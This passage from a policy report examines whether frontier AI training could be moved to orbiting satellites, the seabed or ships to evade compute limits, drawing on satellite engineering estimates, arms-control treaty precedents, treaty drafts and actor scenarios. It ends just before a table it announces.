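Each satellite has to get rid of its heat by radiating it into space. The power a surface can radiate rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so hotter radiators can be smaller. New Atlas describes double-sided radiators with an area of 110 square metres. If both sides radiate perfectly, shedding 175 kilowatts would require a temperature of

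(175,000 W ÷ (220 m² × 5.67 × 10^-8))^(1/4) ≈ 344 K,

or 71°C. Real radiators would have to run hotter still. Forethought puts the practical limit for the coolant at about 40 to 60°C, because current chips slow down at about 85°C. SpaceX would therefore need chips that tolerate more heat, larger radiators or a lower average power. Larger radiators add weight, but they do not rule out the design. People often call cooling a fatal obstacle for orbital data centers, but Forethought estimates that it would account for only about 2% to 5% of the total cost.

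### Links between satellites

Laser links between commercial satellites now carry about 1 to 100 gigabits per second, according to Forethought. Google's Suncatcher project proposes links of 1 to 2 terabits per second between satellites that fly within about a kilometre of each other, instead of thousands of kilometres apart.

Van Berkel compared 8,000 satellites with 8,000 racks on land, each group drawing about a gigawatt. On land, layers of switches connect every rack to every other, and the network can carry 28,800 terabytes per second between one half of the group and the other. He assumed that each satellite would have laser links only to its nearest neighbours, at 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second. The two halves of the satellite group could then exchange 10 terabytes per second if the satellites were arranged as a cube, and 2.25 if they were arranged as a flat sheet. He used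 this gap to estimate that training would cost at least 100 times as much in orbit as on land.

The penalty would be smaller for the reference cluster, because it would do less arithmetic while waiting for the network. Take a cube with 11 satellites along each edge, 1,331 in all, which would draw about 160 megawatts at SpaceX's 120 kilowatts each. In van Berkel's design, links also join opposite faces of the cube, so any division into halves cuts twice as many links as one face has satellites. The capacity between the halves is

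2 × 11² × 12.5 GB/s ≈ 3 TB/s.

Each training step would need 0.17 seconds of computation, but sending its 12 terabytes of data between satellites would take 4 seconds. At that rate, a record run that takes 165 days on land would take about 11 years in orbit, more than twice the satellites' expected life. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, would take about 80 days instead of 3.3. The usual methods of averaging gradients on such a network send the data across it more than once, which could triple the delay.

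With Google's proposed links, at 2 terabits per second, the 12 terabytes would cross in 0.2 seconds, and the record run would take about a year, or two years if the data had to cross three times. But Google's study covers a flat formation of 81 satellites. The cube would have 16 times as many, a few hundred metres apart, with about 8,000 laser terminals that must stay precisely aimed. The satellites would have to avoid shading each other's solar panels, and debris from one collision could destroy neighbouring satellites.

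Putting more computing into each satellite would not fix the network, since fewer satellites have fewer links between them. With 343 satellites in a seven-by-seven-by-seven cube, the 100-gigabit links would need nearly 10 seconds per training step. Starcloud proposes docking modules of about 40 megawatts to a central spine, so that cables could replace the laser links. Four or five modules could hold the reference cluster, but nobody has assembled anything like this in space.

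Exchanging data less often would also reduce the delay. If each satellite trained its own copy of the model for 100 steps before averaging, the 4-second exchange would add an average of only 0.04 seconds per step. Researchers have trained models of modest size this way over ordinary internet connections, although Van Berkel sees no obvious alternative to frequent averaging. Scher and Thiergart's concern about runs spread over many sites depends partly on such methods. These methods may need more computation to reach the same quality, and nobody has publicly shown that they work for a frontier model. If they did, slow links would no longer be a strong reason to expect training to stay on Earth.

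The National Security Data and Policy Institute expects training to be among the first work to move to orbit because it runs in batches and can tolerate the delay in communicating with the ground. That is true of the link to Earth, but the institute does not address the far heavier traffic between satellites. Companies' current plans suggest that other work will come first. According to Mediasat, Nvidia presents its orbital computers as a way to run finished models and process images of the Earth.

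Failures would be harder to manage in orbit than on the seabed, where a barge can raise hardware for repair. Turyshev's cost model assumes that operators will launch replacements instead of making repairs in orbit. Forethought estimates that radiation would cause 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable memory errors per chip per year, or about 3 to 27 a day across 100,000 chips. That is fewer than the 47 daily interruptions estimated from Meta's run, though an undetected error might spoil a saved copy of the model. Permanent damage seems less of a concern, since a Google chip survived about 20 times the radiation dose it would receive in five years in orbit behind shielding.

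### Visible satellites and invisible work

Hiding the reference cluster in orbit would be much harder than hiding it on the seabed. A commercial operator has to reveal its plans before it launches anything. The FCC (2026) published a notice of SpaceX's application, including the number of satellites and their lowest altitude, while the first launch was at least a year away. A military operator could avoid this disclosure, but other states can detect the launch and track what it puts in orbit by radar. A Starmind satellite would be 70 metres across, and more than a thousand of them in close formation would be easy to find.

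The satellites would also give off infrared light, since nearly all the electricity their chips use turns into heat. Van Berkel describes this as a major problem for infrared astronomers. The European radio telescope LOFAR has picked up stray radio signals from Starlink satellites. Forethought therefore calls orbital data centers unusually easy to observe. It also calls them easy to destroy, because an anti-satellite weapon can reach them. Using one would scatter debris that threatened the attacker's own satellites.

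None of these observations would show what the chips were computing. Infrared measurements could indicate how much power a satellite was using, but a satellite running a chatbot might give off as much heat as one training a model. The laser beams between satellites are narrow, so a telescope on the ground could not read their traffic. A state could declare that a constellation was for inference, let everyone track it, and still train a model on it.

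The layout of the hardware would offer some evidence of whether it was meant for training. Satellites that only run finished models can work independently and fly far apart, while training over fast laser links requires a tight formation. A thousand AI satellites a few hundred metres apart would suggest that their owner meant to use them as one machine, though possibly to run very large models rather than train them. Seabed pods would offer similar clues to an inspector who could examine them. Teague and colleagues expect a pod designed for evasion to differ clearly from a commercial one, and pods that each served customers independently would not need heavy cabling between them.

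A better test would be to measure the satellites' links before launch. With 100-gigabit links, the cube of 1,331 satellites would need more than two years to reach 10^26 FLOP by the usual training method. Inspectors who knew the chips and the link speeds could therefore roughly estimate the largest run the constellation could finish. But the operator could exceed that estimate by sending up new software after the inspection and switching to a training method that exchanged less data.

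## Arms control at sea, in space and in Antarctica as a precedent

No state today has the right to inspect a constellation's links before launch, or to send a drone to look at a suspected cluster on the seabed. Governments have granted each other similar rights before. Between 1959 and 1971 they agreed on four treaties that kept nuclear weapons or nuclear tests out of places beyond national territory, and navies later found ways to stop weapons shipments on the high seas.

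### Antarctica

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1959). Seven of them claimed territory in Antarctica, and the treaty froze the claims without settling them. It reserves the area south of 60°S for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. Soldiers may still go there to support research.

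The Antarctic Treaty has the strongest inspection rights of the four treaties. The original signatories, and later members that do substantial research in Antarctica, may appoint their own citizens as observers. An observer may enter any station at any time and examine its equipment, and the host may not refuse or ask for notice. Members may also fly over any area. Each member must announce its expeditions and stations in advance, as well as any military personnel or equipment it sends to support research.

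Governments have carried out dozens of inspections under the Antarctic Treaty since the 1960s, and no inspection has publicly reported a military base or a weapons test. The US Navy ran a small nuclear reactor at McMurdo Station from 1962 to 1972. The treaty allowed this because it bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste, but not reactors. The United States then shipped the reactor and thousands of tonnes of contaminated soil home.

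Inspections are less useful when equipment has both civilian and military uses. Some Western analysts suspect that satellite ground stations at Chinese research bases could also serve the military, but an inspector cannot tell from an antenna who uses the data. The treaty also preserves the freedom of the high seas, so observers may inspect a ship only where it loads or unloads in Antarctica. They could inspect a container of AI chips on the ice at any time, but would have no right to board a barge anchored well offshore with the same chips.

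### The test ban of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty has no inspections. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, at "any place under its jurisdiction or control". That wording covers a state's ships and satellites as well as its territory. They had also discussed banning underground tests, but the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered two or three. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to detect.

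For the rest, each government relied on its own sensors. Aircraft collected radioactive dust, underwater microphones picked up sound, and from October 1963 American Vela satellites monitored for the flash and radiation of an explosion.

None of the three founding members has openly broken the ban. France and China never joined, and they tested above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty did not reduce testing, since the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, though nearly all the later ones were underground.

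One suspected violation remains unsolved. On 22 September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash, the usual signature of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. A panel of scientists advising the White House thought the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion. Many intelligence analysts believed that Israel had tested a weapon, perhaps with South African help, and both countries belonged to the treaty. No government has admitted to a test. The case suggests that sensors alone may not settle what happened in a remote ocean, even when the suspected event is as conspicuous as a nuclear explosion.

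### Orbit, and the dispute of 2024

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or elsewhere in space. It does not cover conventional weapons, or missiles that only pass through space. The Soviet Union exploited the wording with a missile that would have entered orbit and dropped its warhead before completing a full orbit. The US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that the missile did not violate the treaty.

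States may visit each other's installations on the Moon if they give notice and allow visits in return, but they have no such right in orbit. They can track a satellite and watch its launch, but they have to infer anything else about it.

In February 2024 the US government said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the Outer Space Treaty, and officials told reporters that it was nuclear. President Putin denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space. US officials later linked the project to Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in 2022. Russia said the satellite was testing how electronics withstand radiation. A US official replied that no other spacecraft used that orbit and that the radiation there was too weak for such tests. US officials did not claim that the satellite carried a warhead. Its location was publicly known, but the two governments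 disagreed about its purpose.

The treaty has no body that could settle the matter, so the United States and Japan took it to the UN Security Council. Their draft resolution restated Article IV and called on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. On 24 April 2024, 13 of the 15 members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia objected that the text ignored other weapons in space, and in May it proposed a broader one, which failed with seven votes for and seven against. In December the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted a text much like the one Russia had vetoed, but the Assembly's resolutions are not binding.

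No public evidence shows that any state has ever put a nuclear weapon in orbit. The dispute still shows that other governments can do little when they suspect a permanent member of the Security Council of preparing to do so.

### The seabed

In the 1960s governments began to worry that better ocean technology would let states put missile launchers on the sea floor. President Nixon wanted a treaty that would "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start", according to Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*. The Soviet Union and the United States first proposed different drafts, then submitted a joint one in October 1969. The UN General Assembly approved the final text in 1970 by 104 votes to 2, according to *Seabed Treaty* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US arms-control organisation.

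The *Seabed Treaty* (1971), reproduced by NTI, forbids its members to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, or structures designed to store, test or launch them, on or under the seabed more than 12 nautical miles from shore. Submarines may still carry the same weapons through the water above.

A member that suspects a violation works through several steps:

- It may observe the activity beyond the 12-mile zone, provided that it does not interfere.
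- If it still has doubts, it consults the responsible state.
- If consultation fails, it tells the other members, and the governments concerned cooperate on whatever further checks they can agree, which may include an inspection.
- If serious doubts remain, it may go to the Security Council.

An inspection thus normally requires the suspected state's consent, unless nobody can identify the installation's owner. In that case, a member with suspicions must first ask the states in the region about it. If none of them proves responsible, the member may inspect it, inviting those states to take part.

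Smaller states doubted that they could check anything on the ocean floor, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The drafters therefore let them ask another state for help. Members reviewed the treaty in 1977, 1983 and 1989 and have not held a review conference since. No member has publicly accused another of breaking it, but probably few have checked closely.

The treaty's right of observation begins 12 miles from the coast, and inside that line the coastal state is exempt from the ban. A state that hid the reference cluster on the seabed would probably keep it close to its own coast, where a right modelled on this treaty would not allow a foreign drone to observe it.

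### Stopping a ship on the high seas

Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lists five reasons a warship may board a foreign merchant ship without its flag state's permission: piracy, slave trading, unauthorised broadcasting, having no nationality, and hiding that it shares the warship's nationality. The list does not include weapons or AI chips.

The limits of this right became clear in December 2002, when a Spanish frigate, acting on American information, stopped the freighter *So San* about 600 miles off Yemen. The ship flew no flag, and the crew had painted over its name, so the Spanish had grounds to board. They found 15 North Korean Scud missiles under sacks of cement. Yemen then said it had bought them. The US government concluded that no rule of international law forbade the sale, and two days later the ship sailed on with its cargo.

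In May 2003 President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which states promise to use their existing powers to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials. More than 100 states have endorsed it, though China and India have not. The initiative created no new right to board ships. In its best-known success, the German owner of the *BBC China* agreed in October 2003 to divert the ship to Italy, where officials removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya.

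The United States also signed boarding agreements with 11 flag states. Under the one with Liberia, an American officer who suspects a Liberian ship asks the Liberian government for permission to board. If Liberia does not answer within two hours, the officer may treat the request as granted. Liberia keeps jurisdiction over the ship and its cargo unless it waives that right. Panama and the Marshall Islands signed similar agreements.

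An operator at sea might register its vessel in Liberia or Panama because they are lenient, but both agreed in 2004 to let the US Navy board their ships in some cases. The agreements cover weapons, not AI chips, though the United States and either country could extend theirs by amending a definition. An operator could avoid these agreements by registering in a country that hasn't signed one. When the Security Council tightened sanctions on North Korea in 2017, it still made inspections on the high seas subject to the flag state's consent.

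### How far the analogy goes

The bans on weapons in orbit and on the seabed lasted partly because members gave up little. A submarine hides missiles better than a fixed launcher on the sea floor, and a missile on land is easier to control than a bomb in orbit. The table compares the four treaties with a possible limit on frontier training beyond national jurisdiction.

| Agreement | Was the activity already common? | Can outsiders detect a violation? | What members could still do |
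|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | No, apart from a few military expeditions | Usually, because observers can go anywhere | Keep bases everywhere else |
| Partial Test Ban | Yes | Usually, from fallout, flashes and sound | Test underground |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article IV | No | They can track the satellite but not see its payload | Keep missiles on land and in submarines |
| Seabed Treaty | No | Only by a close look | Keep missiles in submarines |
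| Limit on frontier training at sea or in orbit | Not at this scale, but companies are already launching AI chips | They can see most of the hardware but not the computation | Train on land, unless the agreement limits that too |

The test ban is the exception, because its members gave up something they were doing regularly. They were willing to do so because they could continue testing underground. The United States and China might accept a limit on offshore and orbital training for a similar reason, since they would lose almost nothing if they could still train on land. The limit would close off a way to evade compute governance before anyone depended on it, but it would not slow AI development, just as the test ban did not slow nuclear testing.

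Commercial interest makes computing harder to limit than weapons. No company's business depended on putting missiles on the seabed, whereas American and Chinese companies already have plans for orbital computing. Orbital computing also has many uses that a treaty would have no reason to ban, such as processing images of the Earth.

The other difficulty is that a limit on training would ban one use of an otherwise legal object, whereas Article IV bans the object itself. A nuclear warhead in orbit is a violation whatever its owner intends. A telescope cannot distinguish satellites training a model from satellites serving a busy chatbot, so a dispute over a constellation would resemble the one over Cosmos 2553, with each side arguing from the shape of an orbit and from intelligence it could not publish.

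The scale of AI compute would make inspection easier, however. One concealed warhead on one satellite would violate Article IV, but a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would take hundreds of satellites, even with the newest chips, and those chips come from a handful of factories. States could therefore limit the number of chips in orbit, which they can count before launch, instead of the computation, which they cannot see afterwards. Such a rule would be much closer to Article IV. But a low limit would also stop companies from running trained models in orbit, and companies would resist it more strongly each year as they launched more satellites. A limit would therefore be easiest to agree on in the next few years, before much AI compute is in orbit.

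### What proposals for AI treaties cover

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI calculates that 100,000 H100s would reach that limit in under three hours. The assumptions used for the reference cluster give about eight hours, because MIRI assumes lower-precision arithmetic and higher utilisation. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be monitored in a declared facility.

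The draft has no clause on computing at sea or in orbit. It cites the Outer Space Treaty as a model for amendment and withdrawal, but not for its rule about orbit. Members must enforce the limits "within their jurisdiction", which should include ships and satellites on their registers. The inspection rules fit land better. They suggest, for example, that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of an international airport. A boat at 25 knots covers

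25 × 12 = 300 nautical miles

in that time, so a barge could pass the test even 100 miles beyond the edge of an exclusive economic zone. A satellite never could. Nvidia's orbital computer has 72 chips, and at the average power of Nvidia's 2026 output they would equal

72 × (100,000 ÷ 26,000) ≈ 280 H100s,

or more than 17 times the 16-H100 limit. Since every cluster above that limit must be open to physical inspection, a literal reading would forbid any satellite that carried one such computer. The drafters may not have intended this.

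Under the draft treaty, a member that suspects a hidden site can ask for a challenge inspection. The state "in which the site is present" must grant access within 24 hours, but a ship on the high seas is not in any state. The clause is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows inspections on a member's territory or "in any other place under the jurisdiction or control" of that member. MIRI's commentary quotes this phrase, but the draft clause omits it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, also takes some of its principles from the convention.

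Challenge inspections would also need the agreement of every member of an executive council, which at first would include only the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own satellites, as Russia blocked the 2024 resolution.

The draft has stronger rules on moving chips. Members would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving any. They would normally have to refuse sales to "entities outside a Party State", which would presumably include a company based on a barge. As a last resort, members could seize or destroy a forbidden cluster, and other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A flag state that had not joined would have made no such promise, and boarding its ship without permission would still break the rule that stopped Britain from acting against the radio ships.

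Scher and Thiergart discuss verification methods and do not draft a treaty. The summary of their report makes no separate provision for ships or satellites. They note that where monitoring technology is immature, inspectors with physical access can often check compliance instead. Inspectors could board a barge if the flag state agreed, but they could not reach a satellite in orbit. One of their technical methods would suit satellites better. They suggest limiting the data that can pass between groups of chips, for example groups of 128, so that each group can answer users but the groups cannot efficiently train a model together. Inspectors could check a satellite's laser links against such a limit before launch. Baker and colleagues' proposal to search suppliers' documents would also work for clusters outside national territory, because shipyards and satellite factories have to buy the same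 equipment as builders on land.

The older treaties suggest a clause that would fill the gap. Each member would:

- accept the limits for every cluster under its jurisdiction or control anywhere, including on ships, on the seabed and in orbit, as in the test ban
- announce any large shipment of chips to a port or launch site, and let other members count the chips and test the links before departure, as an extension of the Antarctic rules
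- agree in advance to boardings of ships on its register, with a short deadline for objections, as Liberia did
- let other members survey its coastal waters for underwater clusters, which the Seabed Treaty does not require
- allow any member to inspect a cluster that no state acknowledges, as the Seabed Treaty does for unidentified installations

Governments would probably resist the coastal surveys most, because drones looking for servers could also find submarines and military cables. Counting chips at a launch site raises a similar problem, since SpaceX also launches American spy satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limited inspections at missile plants under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. For 13 years, inspectors stationed outside designated plants could weigh any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile and sometimes X-ray it, but they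 could not enter the plants. Inspectors could check shipments at the gate of a satellite factory in much the same way, without seeing what else the company was building.

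## Scenarios of ungoverned frontier training and the actors who could attempt them

A treaty clause on ships and satellites would be worth negotiating only if someone could use them to train a frontier model. No public evidence shows anyone planning a cluster as large as the reference cluster to escape regulation, so the scenarios below are based on what each actor has and lacks. The table covers five actors who might attempt this training.

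| | Private group on a platform | Developer that moves offshore | Small state that sells a flag | Major power under a treaty | Launching company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Grey market only | Owns or rents many | None | Its own or an ally's | Buys them lawfully |
| Power | Must buy fuel or panels | Can pay for any source | None to offer at sea | Its own grid | Solar panels in orbit |
| Money | Only with a very rich backer | Ample | Registration fees | Ample | Ample |
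| Rockets | None | Must buy launches | None | Its own | Its own |
| A government's protection | None | A flag state's, at most | Its own, which is weak | Its own | Its own, while it consents |
| Who could stop it | Chip-exporting states, nearby coastal states, the founders' home states | Its home state | Larger states with influence over it | Nobody directly; rivals could retaliate | Its home government |
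| First visible sign | A large chip order from an unknown buyer | Staff who talk, or chips with a new delivery address | A new registration law | An informant, or a gap in the chip count | A public licence application |

### A private group on a platform or micronation

A private group might want to publish a model that no regulator had approved, or to prove that training one needs nobody's permission. It would have little to work with. A sum like the $140 million that the wave-power company Panthalassa raised would buy about a fortieth of the reference cluster, or 2,500 chips. To reach the EU threshold, they would need

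10^25 ÷ (2,500 × 10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 1.1 × 10^7 seconds,

or 132 days. Reaching California's threshold would take 3.6 years. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* gives about 10^25 FLOP as the size of the largest training runs in 2024, so the group could repeat a run of that size about two years late, though newer algorithms would get more out of the same computation.

A billionaire could pay for the whole cluster but would still need to buy 100,000 H100-equivalents on the grey market. A bank might be the first to notice the purchases. *Verification methods* suggests that governments could require banks to flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, as American banks already report suspicious transactions. In the early 2010s, one such report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. If the group also declared independence,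 as Giorgio Rosa did at Rose Island, it would reveal its own existence.

A coastal state could remove a platform in its exclusive economic zone, and any navy could board a ship without a flag. The group would have more legal protection on a registered ship farther out, but its members would still be citizens of some country that could prosecute them and their suppliers.

### A frontier developer that moves training offshore

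A company that already trains frontier models has the chips, engineers and money that a private group lacks, but present law gives it little reason to move training to sea. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the maximum penalty under California's law at $1 million, and no company would move billions of dollars of equipment to avoid that. Moving would not avoid the EU's AI Act either, because the Act applies to models placed on the EU market wherever they were trained. A binding limit on training or a long planning dispute over a site on land would be a much stronger reason to move.

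The developer's home state could order it to stop. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. If the developer rented its chips, the government could also act through the company operating them, which could record large training runs and check the developer's claims about them. The developer could reincorporate abroad, but most of its engineers would keep their citizenship, and its lenders and customers would stay where they were.

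It would also struggle to keep the move secret, because so many people would know about it. Under American law, insiders who report securities fraud receive 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $415 million after three whistleblowers revealed that it had misused customers' funds, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. A similar reward for reporting undeclared training runs would give any engineer on the project a financial reason to report it.

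### A small state that sells a lenient flag or registry

A small state could earn fees by registering AI ships or satellites with little scrutiny. It would supply only legal cover, so it would need one of the other actors as a customer. Registering a ship is enough to keep foreign navies from boarding it without the flag state's permission. To register a satellite, the state would have to count as a launching state. It could qualify by procuring the launch, but it would still depend on another country's rocket.

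Panama and Liberia would risk a great deal by registering ships used for ungoverned training, since they also register thousands of ordinary merchant ships that must call at American and European ports. Both have already agreed to let the US Navy board their ships in suspected weapons cases. A tiny registry with little other business would have less to lose, but it could hardly defend its customers. The United States could also require a licence for chip exports to that state, or add the shipowner to the Entity List.

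A state that sells flag registration has to advertise, so the earliest sign would probably be a new registration law or a brochure aimed at data center companies, perhaps years before any chips arrived.

### A major power that hides compute from a treaty body

If a treaty limited frontier training, a state that kept training in secret could overtake rivals that had stopped. The United States and China have the chips, power, money and rockets to attempt this, although American chips come mostly from Taiwan and China's are weaker. No other state could enter their territory or waters to shut a cluster down, so the others could only detect the training and respond, for example by resuming their own.

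They would therefore need to find out quickly. *Verification methods* asks for warnings before the cheating state gains a meaningful advantage, and the reference cluster could complete a record run in 165 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates the task of checking declared computing from the task of making sure that nothing is missing from the declaration. It describes six ways to do both:

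- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The first three methods would give inspectors the most detail, but they need years of research, and a determined state could probably circumvent today's versions. A major power may also make its own chips, and rivals would then have to trust its factories to build in the monitoring features. Separate devices and sensors can monitor only machines that inspectors have already found. People are more likely to reveal a hidden cluster, and whistleblower programmes and interviews are the measures governments could set up soonest. How well these would work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If a state refused to cooperate, the others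 could treat the refusal as a violation, as they do with nuclear inspections.

Customs records would be of little use against a state that made its own chips, so the other members would want an agreed count of its factories' output. If its declared data centers held fewer chips than that count, the gap might be the first sign of cheating. The state would have little reason to hide a cluster in orbit, where everyone could track it, or on the seabed, where repairs could reveal it.

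### A launching company whose government does not regulate it

SpaceX comes closest to this position, with its own rockets, its own AI models and approval for a million satellites. There is no sign that it wants to evade any law. If the US government set no limit on training in orbit, SpaceX could do a frontier run there openly and legally.

Other governments would know about the project years in advance from licence applications. They could close their markets and ground stations to it, but that would hardly affect a training run. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in theory withhold chips, memory or lithography machines, but all three depend on the United States for their defence and would be acting against its interests. In practice, only the United States could stop the run. It would also be responsible for supervising the project under the Outer Space Treaty, so other states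 could at least complain to its government.

### Alternatives on land

All five actors could also stay on land, which would be easier for most of them. A government willing to host the cluster could provide a grid connection, roads and local technicians, and foreign navies could not board the cluster as they could a ship. The best host would be a country with its own data center operators, since an American operator would bring the cluster under American jurisdiction. Richardson and colleagues found that countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa had more than $10 billion of existing or planned projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. The figure indicates that substantial projects can do without American or Chinese operators, though these countries are not lax regulators. The host would still need chips, and the US government could refuse to license their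 export.

Renting would be cheaper than building. At the $8.5 million per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates a large US site costs per year, a cluster of 150 to 200 megawatts would cost its owner

150 to 200 MW × $8.5 million × (165 ÷ 365) ≈ $0.6 billion to $0.8 billion

for a record run. A customer would pay more than that, but still far less than the $5.6 billion it would take to build a cluster. Ansari warns that customers could divide a run among several cloud companies to stay below reporting thresholds, much as money launderers split their deposits. However, the market for rented computing is concentrated in Amazon, Microsoft and Google, followed by Alibaba and Tencent, so two governments have authority over most of the sellers. If they required these companies to share information about large customers, as banks do about suspicious deposits, a divided run would be easier to notice.

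Researchers disagree about whether an operator could hide a large site. Rahman says nobody could hide a frontier-scale data center, because it takes up too much space and uses too much power. Koopmanschap and Barten think disguise might defeat a search even for 100,000 H100-equivalents. The disagreement is partly about size. The reference cluster draws a fifth or less of the power of the largest data centers of 2026, so a state could more plausibly disguise it than a site at the present frontier.

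### Training spread over many small clusters

Large training runs may no longer need all their chips in one building, as engineers once assumed they did. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two alternatives. Large companies may link several of their own data centers, and volunteers may pool their computers over the internet.

Governments could still regulate the companies. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Each site would be enormous and have a well-known owner. Google has worked on a different obstacle, the failures that stop a large run. Its method, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), lets groups of chips train separately and merges their results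 without waiting for groups that have stalled. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, a run divided among 16 groups spent 86% of its time on useful work, compared with 40% for a run that treated the chips as a single group. The team had only about a thousand real chips. If the method works at full scale, slow links and broken parts will be weaker reasons to expect frontier training to stay out of orbit.

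Volunteer runs are much smaller. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, and anyone with suitable hardware could join. It scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of a similar model that Meta trained in a data center and released in 2023. At 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, the run took

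6 × 72 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP,

which the reference cluster would perform in under four hours. The largest run for which an estimate existed in September 2025 was about 1,000 times bigger.

Lidin and colleagues call their run the largest of its kind. 0G Labs (2026), a company that sells decentralised computing, disputes this in a press release and claims to have trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025. However, the number of parameters alone does not determine how much computation a run used.

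The most recent run was smaller but used cheaper machines. Covenant's participants each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data center chips. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 computers, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Computers joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run, and no participant held the whole model. The run was 63% as efficient as the same work on H100s in a data center, and the reference cluster could have done the computation in about 12 minutes. The run shows that a changing group of home computers can train a model, but it was no closer to the frontier in scale.

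Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that internet runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends held, a thousandfold gap would close in

ln 1,000 ÷ ln (20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5 years,

and Epoch's own estimate is five and a half. But neither run of 2026 went beyond the range that Epoch gave for earlier ones, 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Covenant's was near the top of it, and the run on home computers took only about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, so growth may already have slowed.

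Epoch thinks that internet connections would be fast enough for frontier training, and that volunteers' main difficulty would be finding enough chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly what the previous generation of frontier models took. The Bitcoin network's hardware is worth about $30 billion, and the same amount spent on AI chips could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch also infers from published experiments that 10,000 participants might need six times as much computation as a data center to get the same result. It expects volunteers to stay behind the frontier for the rest of the decade.

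A rich developer that owned all its chips would not have to recruit anyone to contribute computing power. Rahman modelled this case and found that sites too small to fall under any proposed monitoring rule could together exceed every compute threshold in law. His estimates extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the AI model, so they are more reliable near the EU threshold than near California's higher one. Ansari expects that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs.

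Rules that apply to chips would still work then, although rules that apply only to large sites would fail. Rahman points out that a distributed run wastes computation and so needs more chips than a run at one site. This makes it harder to carry out without being detected through a chip registry. He recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, and requiring operators to register clusters based on their memory as well as their speed. A registry would apply equally to chips on a barge or a satellite.

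### If a dangerous capability needs less compute

Registers and thresholds work only while training a dangerous model takes a lot of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and eventually small, unmonitored clusters would be enough to train a dangerous model. If a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling compute would probably be hopeless.

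Estimates of algorithmic progress vary because researchers measure different things. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the length of tasks AI systems can complete to estimate a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 37. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a factor of 6. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at how little compute later developers need to match a leading model's earlier capabilities. Its weighted average is 60 and its median 16, and its forecast for the next year is about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. One commenter on LessWrong, where the piece was also posted, accepted a factor of 16 to 26 for the compute needed to reach a given test score, but thought it overestimated progress in the underlying algorithms.

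Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold, and suggests that better training data may explain most of the gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured progress of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its capability scale at a fixed compute budget.

The next table applies this range to a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, the same amount as the reference cluster's record run. It shows how many years until a smaller cluster could train an equally capable model in the same 165 days, calculated as ln(100,000 ÷ number of chips) ÷ ln(yearly factor).

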